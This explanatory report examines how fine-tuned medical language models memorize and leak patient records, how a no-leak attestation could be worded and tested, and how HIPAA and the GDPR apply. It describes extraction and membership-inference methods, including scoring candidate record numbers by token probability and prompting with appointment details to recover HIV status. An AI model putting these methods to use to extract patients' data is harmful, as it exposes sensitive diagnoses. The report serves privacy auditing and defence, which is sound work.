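# Evidence that a fine-tuned model will not leak patient records

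## What a no-leak attestation says and how fine-tuned models leak

A language model is a program that predicts text. Hospitals and software vendors adapt general-purpose models to medical work, such as summarizing charts or drafting discharge letters, by training them further on patients' notes. The adapted model can retain parts of those notes and reproduce them to its users. A regulator, or another hospital that wants to use the model, may therefore ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement that others will rely on, saying that a named model meets a stated privacy claim. The simplest version is "the model will not leak patient records".

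The example throughout is an invented hospital that takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download in full, and trains it further on 100,000 notes, ten from each of 10,000 patients. It then offers the result to other hospitals through an online interface. Every patient has a six-digit record number, so a blind guess is right one time in a million. One percent of the patients, 100 people, have HIV. These figures are realistic. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes models trained further on 10,000 real patient records. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) used family-medicine notes from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, 0.99% of whom had HIV.

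### How fine-tuning works

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens that really do come next become more likely. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

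$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and grows as those probabilities fall. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, specific dataset, here the hospital's notes.

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. With $d = k = 4096$ and a rank $r$ of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original table. LoRA has become the most widely used way to fine-tune language models because it saves computer memory, according to *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025).

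### Why a model retains single records

Memorization is the model's retention of information specific to a training record, beyond what it could infer from general patterns. Training favors memorization because it lowers the loss. Suppose a note contains the record number 482913 and each digit is one token. A model with no information about the number gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so the six digits together contribute 6 × ln 10, or about 13.8, to the sum inside the loss. Storing the number reduces that contribution, which learning the regularities of medicine or grammar cannot do.

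Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *TRAP* using published case reports. They attached an invented patient identifier to each case and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. A model can answer reliably only if it has stored which patient has which disease. On this dataset and two others, the models first learned what the examples had in common and then, with further training, fitted the details specific to each. Smaller datasets and larger learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) both increased memorization.

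Engineers normally stop training when the loss on a held-out set of texts stops improving. In these experiments, this early stopping removed much of the memorization but not all of it, and it protected rare, unpredictable details least. The researchers took 2,000 synthetic job-applicant files and added a question about the applicant's "favorite number" to a small share of them. The answer was a random four-digit value that appeared nowhere in the file. When that share was 1%, the model memorized those twenty numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the same twenty files alone. The ordinary files kept the average loss improving for several more passes through the data, and every pass repeated the twenty numbers. A record number in an otherwise predictable clinical note can be memorized in the same way, because the rest of the text determines when training stops.

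LoRA trains so few numbers that it might have no room for individual records. Wang and Li (2025) offer some support for this in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned versions of the older model GPT-2 on scientific papers, let each model write 1,000 passages freely, and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. When every training example was repeated twenty times, the detector flagged more than half of the passages from full fine-tuning as paraphrases of training text, and almost none from LoRA.

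Other experiments tested whether LoRA models assign suspiciously high probabilities to particular training records. Ran and colleagues found that they often do. On medical exam questions, their best attack reached an AUC of 0.775. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, reached 0.80 on short reports of drug side effects with an adapter of only 262,144 trainable numbers in a seven-billion-weight model, and higher ranks increased memorization up to a plateau. The two sets of findings are compatible because a LoRA model may seldom reproduce its training text and still carry a measurable trace of each record. Using LoRA therefore cannot support an attestation by itself.

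### Copied text in clinical notes

Repetition adds to the problem because each copy of a sentence gives the model another chance to memorize it. If the example hospital makes three passes through its notes, the model is trained three times on a sentence that appears in one note, but thirty times on a sentence that clinicians have copied into all ten of a patient's notes.

Clinicians copy text forward on a large scale. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from one US health system and counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026),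 in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, found a similar trend in one intensive care unit, where the copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. Software that drafts notes from the recorded consultation may reverse the trend, although older records will keep their duplicates. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency department notes contained less copied-forward text when clinicians used such software.

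It is less certain how much this copying increases memorization. Ronaghi and colleagues infer that it probably amplifies it. Their model reproduced some passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, and 37.5% of these appeared in several of that patient's notes. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the passages the model did not reproduce were also repeated, and half of all words in Steinkamp's data are repeated. There is also evidence that repetition alone does not determine what a model memorizes. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries and compared how often each name occurred with how often they could extract it. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among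 the most frequent, but the models memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. Deleting duplicates is probably worthwhile, but doing so does not show that the unrepeated details are safe.

### What can leak

The most obvious leak is verbatim text, such as a sentence from a note or a record number. Extraction means getting a model to output information from its training records. It is narrower than memorization because a model can encode a passage without reliably reproducing it under any prompt, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They add that output matching a training record is not by itself evidence of memorization, since a capable model will complete a stock phrase correctly without having seen that note. They propose running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data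 and counting only what exceeds that baseline.

A model can also disclose a diagnosis without repeating the record's wording. If the original note reads "HIV positive" and the model writes that the patient takes antiretroviral drugs, an exact-match test misses the disclosure. Savine gives a milder example from the side-effect reports, where "maternal nimesulide use" and "maternal use of nimesulide" state the same fact, but the reordered version scored 54% on a measure of matching text. Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. Ouyang reports in *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk* that MIT researchers consider revealing a patient's age fairly benign compared with revealing HIV or alcohol abuse.

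A model can also leak the fact that a person was in its training data. Working this out is called membership inference. For the example hospital, it would reveal only that someone had been a patient there. If the hospital had trained only on notes from its HIV clinic, it would in effect reveal a diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) tested membership inference on diagnostic models for images, heart traces and health records. The attack was close to guesswork on average but almost perfect against a small group of patients. Those were not language models, but the same concern applies when wording an attestation. Some patients can be almost certain to be exposed even when the average risk is low, so the promise should hold for each patient.

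### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with a text-only interface sees only what the model writes. They need about a thousand attempts to obtain a passage that the model produces once in a thousand answers. Some memorized text is too improbable for an attacker to extract this way. Cooper and colleagues found book passages that a large open model had demonstrably memorized, even though the probability of generating them was as low as $10^{-27}$.

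If the interface also returns token probabilities, an attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to write a patient's record number. The attacker can submit the patient's name followed by each of the million candidate record numbers and read off the probability of each. The correct number may stand out even though the model would almost never have written it.

An attacker who downloads the weights gets all of this on a private machine, with no query limit or log, and can also see the model's internal calculations. A hospital can't cut off that access the way it could switch off an interface. Ran and colleagues showed that attacks improve when the attacker compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, because text that was easy to predict anyway scores well on both. The example hospital started from a public model, so anyone who obtained its weights could make that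 comparison.

### Turning the claim into one that a test can check

The statement "The model will not leak patient records" leaves nearly all of this unspecified. No amount of testing could confirm it, though a single successful extraction might refute it. Readers could also disagree about whether a mention of antiretroviral drugs counts as a leak. To be complete, the statement must specify five things.

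A no-leak attestation has to specify the model version, because training longer on the same notes with the same recipe leaves more of them in the model. It also has to specify which information is covered, such as record numbers, HIV status, membership in the training data, or some combination. It must describe the attacker's prior knowledge, access and effort. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, says in Ouyang's article that an attacker who must already have a dozen of a patient's laboratory results to extract anything poses very little risk. The attestation also needs a time span, because queries accumulate and attacks improve.

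The last item is the tolerated probability. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, tie it to the number of attempts. If one answer contains the target text with probability $q$, then $n$ independent answers contain it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

They decline to recommend a limit, since a rate that is acceptable for generic phrases may be intolerable for personal details. For the example hospital, a testable attestation about record numbers could read:

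> The hospital will serve model version 1.0 through a text-only interface from 1 January to 31 December 2027. It fine-tuned the model on the notes of 10,000 patients. If an attacker knows the name, date of birth and last visit date of any one of these patients, and sends at most 1,000 queries about that patient during the year, the probability that the patient's record number appears in any of the answers is at most 1%.

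By the formula, this permits a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per answer, which is ten times that of a model that had never seen the notes and produced a random six-digit number each time. That model's probability would be 1 in 1,000,000 per answer, or about 0.1% over the 1,000 queries.

Small changes in wording can change the result greatly. If the cap were 1,000 queries a day and each answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the number, an attacker who persisted for a year would have about a 97% chance of seeing it. The words "any one of" also matter, because a 1% risk for each patient allows an expected 100 disclosures if someone targets all 10,000. No model could meet a promise that no patient's number will ever appear, because ten million random six-digit answers would include about ten correct ones by luck, though the attacker would need outside information to recognize them.

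HIV status needs a separate clause. An attacker who guesses that a random patient has HIV is right one time in a hundred without a model, and would be right more often with a medication list. The fair baseline is therefore the same attacker using a model trained without the patient's notes. The clause could state that access to version 1.0 raises the attacker's estimate by at most one percentage point over that baseline. Neither clause covers membership, and an attestation that leaves it out should state that it does.

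A hospital could offer four kinds of evidence for such claims. In an extraction audit, testers try to extract real training records from the finished model and count the successes. Canaries are artificial records that the hospital plants in the training data to measure how strongly the model retains them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data, such as a note or a patient, can change the probability of any training outcome. Unlearning changes a trained model to try to make it behave as if chosen records had never been in its training data.

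## What health privacy law asks to be shown

In the United States, a regulator would judge such evidence mainly against the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule applies to "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers, and parts of it also apply to vendors that handle patient data for them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the rule, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces it. In the European Union, a regulator would use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all kinds of personal data. Both were drafted with files and databases in mind, so applying their tests to a language model takes some interpretation.

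### When information is protected

HIPAA's restrictions apply to protected health information (PHI). The heart of the definition is "individually identifiable health information", whose wording appears in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules. Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- A health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it.
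- It relates to a person's health, care or payment for care.
- It identifies that person, or there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so.

Protected health information (PHI) can exist in any medium, electronic or otherwise, according to *§ 160.103 Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

The example hospital's notes are plainly PHI. Its model's weights are a harder case because nobody can read a patient's history in them directly. But the definition depends on what someone could do with the information. If a user can type a patient's name and get back her record number and diagnosis, the weights must hold that information in some form. They would contain PHI even if details about only 50 of the 10,000 patients were recoverable.

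In January 2025, when HHS proposed changes to HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs the safeguards for electronic PHI, it wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organization maintains. This statement implies that a model can hold PHI but doesn't explain how to tell whether a particular model does. If the weights are PHI, sending them to another hospital is a disclosure that needs a legal basis, and a vendor's duty to return or destroy PHI when a contract ends may extend to them.

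The Security Rule proposal has since stalled. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm suspects that HHS will finalize only the less controversial parts. In July, another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), reported the delay.

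### De-identifying the notes before training

Hospitals usually try to avoid the question by de-identifying notes before training on them. According to HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the Privacy Rule lets a hospital use PHI to create de-identified information and does not restrict what it then does with the result. By this reasoning, a model trained only on de-identified notes has no PHI to leak. The guidance is the department's reading of its own rule, and a disclaimer in the official listing, HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, states that such documents lack the force of law.

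The regulation itself, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives hospitals two methods. The simpler one, known as Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 types of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
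- dates tied to the person, except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

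The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify a patient.

For the example hospital, complete removal would settle the first clause of its attestation, because a model cannot memorize record numbers that were never in its training data. The names, birth dates and visit dates that the attacker was supposed to start from would also be gone. Removal would not settle the HIV clause, because a diagnosis is not on the list. The notes would still record which patients are HIV positive, along with their age, sex, state and medical history.

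Such a note is easier to trace to a person if its details are unusual. HHS cites an estimate that about 0.04% of US residents have a unique combination of birth year, gender and three-digit ZIP code, all of which Safe Harbor generally leaves in place. If the combination instead includes the full birth date and five-digit ZIP code, which Safe Harbor removes, the share is over 50%. If the hospital's patients resembled the general population, Safe Harbor would reduce the number with a unique combination from more than 5,000 to about four. To identify one of them, an attacker would also need a second source that contains names, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. HHS notes that North Carolina provided its register for free, while Wisconsin charged over $15,000.

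Those estimates cover three columns of a table, and a clinical note contains much more. HHS acknowledges that a narrative about a patient's history or lifestyle may make identification easy. Its examples show how much judgment it takes to de-identify free text. A hospital must delete a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. It may keep "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell whether this is the patient's address or the site of a car accident. A multiple birth that made the news can identify the mother, even though the list doesn't mention multiple births.

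Language models may make such clues more useful to an attacker. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer personal attributes from notes with the identifiers removed, then used those attributes to narrow down who each patient was. Even the diagnosis alone gave some information about the patient's neighborhood. They argue that Safe Harbor suits tables, where an identifier sits in its own column, better than prose, where many correlated details together point to the patient. The finding weakens the claim that a model trained on de-identified notes has nothing to leak, but it does not mean that most such notes are traceable, because an attacker still needs outside information to turn a likely neighborhood, age group and income level into a name.

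Removal is also never complete in practice. Suppose each of the hospital's 100,000 notes contains ten listed identifiers, a million in all. Software that catches 99% of them leaves 10,000 behind, an average of one per patient. The misses would probably cluster, because a program that overlooks an unusual surname in one note may overlook it in every note where clinicians pasted the same sentence, and repetition makes memorization more likely. The 99% may also be too high. Developers score such software against reference notes in which the identifiers are already marked, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports identifiers that the software missed and the reference notes left unmarked.

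The regulation allows no error rate for Safe Harbor. According to HHS, a hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears in the record, if it is recognizable as an identifier. A hospital that knows its software misses some names therefore has a weak claim to Safe Harbor.

Because of its actual-knowledge condition, Safe Harbor gives a hospital little legal reason to test its model. HHS says that being aware of studies on re-identification does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge, since the department does not expect it to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. A hospital could therefore know about the research on extraction and still use Safe Harbor. But if its own audit extracted text that pointed to a recognizable patient, it would probably lose that protection, because it would then know that the notes could identify someone.

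### Expert determination

The second method is more demanding and fits a model better. A person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results that justify this conclusion, and the hospital must give that analysis to the Office for Civil Rights on request.

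HHS sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk because the same data can carry different risks in different settings. The expert has to set a level that suits the recipient. HHS also prescribes no value of $k$ for $k$-anonymity, a common technique in which every released record must match at least $k$ people on the details that an attacker could look up. Some state and federal agencies do set minimum group sizes for the tables they publish.

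The phrase "anticipated recipient" serves much the same purpose as the description of the attacker in a technical attestation. If the example hospital offers its model to ten partner hospitals through a text-only interface, the recipients are the staff of those hospitals. HHS allows an expert to consider an agreement in which recipients promise not to identify anyone. If the hospital publishes the weights, the recipients are everyone with a suitable computer, and no agreement binds them. A determination made for the interface would not cover the published weights, even though the model is the same.

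An expert could examine either the notes or the model. HHS's guidance discusses data sets, and the usual practice is to assess the notes. But if the hospital trains the model on its own machines, the notes stay in the hospital and the partner hospitals receive only the model's answers, so the risk that matters is what those answers reveal. That risk could be much lower than the risk from handing over the notes, because a model reproduces only some of its training data. Assessing the model instead of the notes would extend the guidance, and the expert would have to explain why the methods for measuring leakage from models count as "generally accepted", as the regulation requires.

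In the typical attack on a data set in HHS's guidance, the attacker has a record without a name and tries to attach one. Someone attacking the hospital's model may instead start with a name and ask for the diagnosis. HHS mentions in passing that an expert should consider how someone could infer sensitive knowledge, but its worked examples are all about linking records to names. An expert who followed only those examples could miss the attack that the HIV clause is meant to cover.

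Two pieces of HHS's advice apply more easily to models. Some experts issue certifications that expire, because computing power and the supply of outside data change. The example attestation expires at the end of 2027 for the same reason. HHS also tells experts to check that recipients cannot combine a new release with earlier ones to identify someone. For a model, that means assessing version 1.1 together with version 1.0, since differences between their answers may reveal whose notes the hospital added or removed between versions.

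### The breach test

A separate HIPAA test applies after an incident. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* begins by defining a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI in a way the Privacy Rule does not permit. According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, the law presumes that such an incident is a breach unless the organization demonstrates a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. The organization must base this on a risk assessment that covers at least four factors: the nature of the information (including the types of identifiers and the likelihood of re-identification), who received it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organization has since reduced the risk.

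Suppose a doctor at a partner hospital asks the model for a sample discharge letter, and the letter contains a real patient's name and HIV status. The doctor has seen the information, which counts against the hospital. But the doctor is bound by confidentiality and can confirm that the letter has been deleted, so the hospital may be able to show a low probability of compromise. If someone steals the model's weights, the hospital does not know who has them and cannot get them back. Its case would depend almost entirely on how hard it is to extract patient information from the model, and it would need evidence of this gathered before the theft.

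The burden of proof makes this test stricter than it sounds, because the presumption of a breach stands when evidence is missing. But the test begins only when somebody notices a problem. The real and invented patients in a model's output can look alike, so the doctor who received the letter might assume that the name was made up.

### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

HHS published a major revision of the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). HHS told the GAO that it wanted to remove obstacles to coordinated care and to patients' access to their own records. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that providers will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, and about 240 days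 from publication to comply with the rule. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) also describes faster access, along with new rules for health apps.

These accounts describe no change to de-identification. According to the July 2026 eCFR version, the regulation that contains Safe Harbor and expert determination last changed in 2013, and both methods appear unchanged. A hospital that signs an attestation for 2027 would therefore be using tests that HHS last revised years before it could have considered language models.

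### The European test

In Europe the corresponding question is whether a model is anonymous, because the GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), issued at the request of the Irish authority.

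The EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, it wrote, even though it no longer looks like the original data. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be "insignificant" for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
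- that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers, whether on purpose or by accident.

An authority must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, including people who were never meant to have the model. It must weigh the cost and time involved, the outside information available and the technology of the day. The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, a 2016 case in which the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that the risk is insignificant if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labor.

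The EDPB's test is harder for the example hospital to meet than expert determination. An expert can limit the analysis to the recipients that the hospital expects, while the EDPB asks authorities to consider unintended reuse and disclosure as well. Restricting users to a text-only interface would help reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries. It would do little about the likelihood of extracting data directly from the model, because the EDPB wants the assessment to include direct access to the model. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

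The EDPB also treats inaccurate information as personal data. If the model wrongly infers that a named patient has HIV, that answer is personal data. An audit that searches the output for exact copies of the training notes would not find that answer.

A model designed to supply personal data from its training set can never be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model meant to answer questions about a specific person with that person's data. A model that a hospital fine-tuned so that doctors could ask it about named patients would fall into this category, but one fine-tuned to draft discharge letters from a chart in the prompt would not.

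### The evidence that authorities examine

The EDPB lists what an authority may look at when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. The list is not exhaustive, and no single item is enough to determine whether the claim is true.

- **Design.** Authorities should look at how the developer chose its data sources, whether it used anonymous or pseudonymized data (data with a code in place of the name), and what it filtered out. They should also check whether its training methods reduced memorization, with differential privacy as the EDPB's main example, and whether it added controls on the model's output.
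- **Engineering checks.** These include code reviews, internal or external audits, and a theoretical analysis of why the chosen measures should work.
- **Attack tests.** The EDPB names attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. The last two try to work backward from the model to the data.
- **Documentation.** This covers the threat model, the risk assessments, who tested the model and how, the results, and what the developer told the organizations that use it about the remaining risk.

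Three of the four kinds of evidence the example hospital could offer fit this list. Extraction audits and canaries are forms of testing, and differential privacy is a training method. The EDPB cautions that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

The ratio of training data to model parameters, which the EDPB suggests developers document, is weaker evidence than some other items. It is relevant because a large model with little training data has more room to store each record. But Savine found measurable memorization even in a very small adapter, and a reassuring ratio would not have revealed it.

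Poor documentation can be a violation in itself. If an authority cannot confirm from the paperwork that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. When a model still contains personal data, the EDPB also expects authorities to consider whether the organization deploying it made an appropriate check that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. A partner hospital in Europe would therefore need to do more than file the attestation.

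The EDPB's opinion does not analyze the GDPR provisions that prohibit processing health data and other "special categories" unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies. It only recalls a Court of Justice ruling that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if the data was collected together, cannot be separated and includes even one sensitive item. A hospital therefore has to look elsewhere for its legal basis for training on patient notes. The opinion also leaves open whether a likelihood of leakage that is insignificant for an email address is still insignificant for an HIV diagnosis.

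### The dispute over whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority took a different position from the EDPB's, arguing in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so no individual's information survives as such. In its view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The authority accepted that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that such attacks were a means reasonably likely to be used.

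The argument from tokens is weak because a model can reproduce the digits of a memorized record number in order, even if each digit is a meaningless token by itself. A hard disk also stores only fragments, yet it can hold personal data. Hamburg's point about effort is better, because the GDPR's test depends on what people are reasonably likely to do. But settling it requires measuring how much work an attack on a particular model takes. The answer will differ from model to model, so models have to be assessed case by case, the approach the EDPB adopted five months later.

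National guidance has mostly taken that approach. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, advised developers in July 2025 to test whether attackers can extract personal data from their models and to document the results. It also accepted that a system built around a non-anonymous model might fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make extraction through the system sufficiently unlikely. That would help a hospital with a text-only interface, though the hospital would remain responsible for the weights on its own servers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies Britain's version of the GDPR, distinguishes models that contain training examples by design from models that reveal them only under attack. Language models belong in the second group, while support vector machines, an older type of classifier, are in the first because they store some of their training examples.

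The Court of Justice has since given more weight to who receives the data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency that handles failing banks had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The comments carried codes, and the agency kept the key that linked the codes to names. The court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people, while remaining personal for the organization with the key.

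The case was not about AI, but its reasoning could apply to models. The example hospital has the original notes, so it can recognize any patient whose details the model reproduces. A partner hospital may be unable to identify a patient from an unfamiliar case history, so it could argue that the model is anonymous in its hands. The argument would fail for an answer that contained a name. Accepting it in other cases would bring European law closer to HIPAA, which considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify the patient.

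In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write a similar idea into the GDPR. Under its draft, information would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organization could. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the change in February 2026 because they thought it would narrow the concept of personal data too far. The EDPB had planned new guidelines on anonymization. In the 2024 opinion it referred authorities to guidance from 2014, whose criteria are whether anyone can single out a person in the data, link records about them or infer information about them.

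### How small the risk has to be

None of these tests requires zero risk, so a hospital does not have to promise that no patient's details will ever appear. HHS writes that properly de-identified data retains a risk that "is very small" but "not zero". The breach rule requires a "low probability", and the EDPB's opinion requires an "insignificant" likelihood.

None of them sets a number for models either. The example hospital proposed a limit of 1% per patient per year for record numbers, and it cannot learn from any official text whether that is acceptable. The 0.04% figure in HHS's guidance, which illustrates a low share of people who stand out by their demographics, would make no sense as a limit on record numbers. Random guesses over 1,000 queries have about a 0.1% chance of including the right number, so a model that had never seen the notes could fail a 0.04% limit without leaking anything.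 A sensible limit for a model has to apply to the risk that the patient's notes add beyond guessing, and the hospital has to measure that added risk.

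## Attempts to extract patient information from trained models

An extraction audit of the finished model is one way to measure how much risk training on patients' notes adds. The testers need the training records but not the model's weights, so the example hospital could run the audit through the same text-only interface that its partners will use.

### How an extraction audit works

An audit of the hospital's two clauses, on record numbers and HIV status, would have six steps.

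1. Choose the patients. The testers draw a random sample from the 10,000 patients in the training data. A sample of 200 would contain only about two people with HIV, so they draw extra patients from that group for the HIV clause.
2. Choose what the attacker knows. The attestation specifies a name, date of birth and last visit date. The testers must leave out anything that gives the answer away, such as a prescription for antiretroviral drugs.
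3. Write the prompts. A model that has learned to continue notes needs a prompt that looks like the top of a note, while a chat model needs a question. It is worth trying several versions, because an attack can fail through poor wording alone.
4. Generate the answers. Many audits use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. The attestation allows 1,000 queries, so the testers should also sample answers at random according to the model's probabilities. A record number that comes up in one random answer in 1,000 may never appear in the greedy one.
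5. Match the answers against the records. An exact search is enough for a record number. HIV status takes a human or automated reader who can recognize a paraphrase or a revealing drug.
6. Compare the results with those for patients outside the training data. If the model gives the right diagnosis just as often for them, it is inferring the diagnosis from the prompt.

For the last step, the hospital can set some patients aside before training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead split their records at random into two halves, trained one model on each half with the same recipe, and used each model as the reference for the other. General medical patterns raise the probabilities in both models and largely cancel out, so the remaining differences are specific to one half's records. But a hospital using this design would not be testing the model it will release.

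### Six levels of attacker knowledge

Ronaghi and colleagues conducted the published audit closest to the example hospital's case. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights, and trained it further on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of 192 small US family practices. The notes still contained names. Patients had 14 notes each on average, and they trained the model on every note three times. The model learned to predict every word of the notes, which is known as continued pretraining, whereas fine-tuning for a particular task often trains a model only on the desired answer, such as a diagnosis.

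Every training patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV. For each diagnosis, the researchers selected 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it, and half of each set had the diagnosis. They matched the resulting four groups by age, sex and number of notes. They prompted the model with six different amounts of background on each patient and had GPT-5 judge whether each output disclosed the diagnosis.

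They scored the results by AUROC, another name for AUC. Here it is the chance that a patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a patient without it, counting ties as half. The scores for patients in the training data were:

| What the attacker knows | Mean of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts: age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
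| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Public facts, name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details: name, date of birth, visit date, provider, practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details and reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Appointment details, reason for the visit and history of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Given public facts about patients, the model recovered diagnoses at about the rate of chance and did no better for training patients than for the matched outsiders. With appointment details, the mean score was 0.22 higher for training patients than for outsiders, and the gap for HIV was 0.32. The HIV score for outsiders was therefore about 0.50, so the model's success with HIV came almost entirely from having trained on those patients' notes. Adding more information about the latest visit did not improve the scores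 further. However, the last two rows don't cover quite the same people, because the researchers dropped patients whose reason for the visit or history mentioned the diagnosis.

### From scores to patients

These scores are easy to misread because they count only outputs that affirmed or denied the diagnosis. With appointment details, that was true of 62 of the 200 outputs about training patients in the HIV test. About 49 of the 62 concerned patients who had HIV. The published figures imply that the model affirmed HIV for 31 of those 49 and for none of the other 13. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of positive patients and the share of negative patients that the model gets right:

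$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{31}{49} + \frac{13}{13}\right) \approx 0.82.$$

About 91 of the 200 training patients had HIV, and a single answer from the model revealed the status of roughly a third of them. About 101 had had an abortion, and a single answer revealed this for 58 of them, with one false positive.

Suppose the example hospital's model behaved the same way. An attacker who asked once about each of the 10,000 patients would get a correct positive answer for about 34 of the 100 who have HIV. In Ronaghi's test, the model raised no false alarms among the roughly 109 training patients without HIV, but a false-alarm rate of 1% could easily produce none in a group that small. Among the hospital's 9,900 patients without HIV, that rate would produce 99 false alarms. A positive answer would then be right about one time in four, far above the attacker's 1% starting point. The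 hospital's HIV clause allows an increase of only one percentage point.

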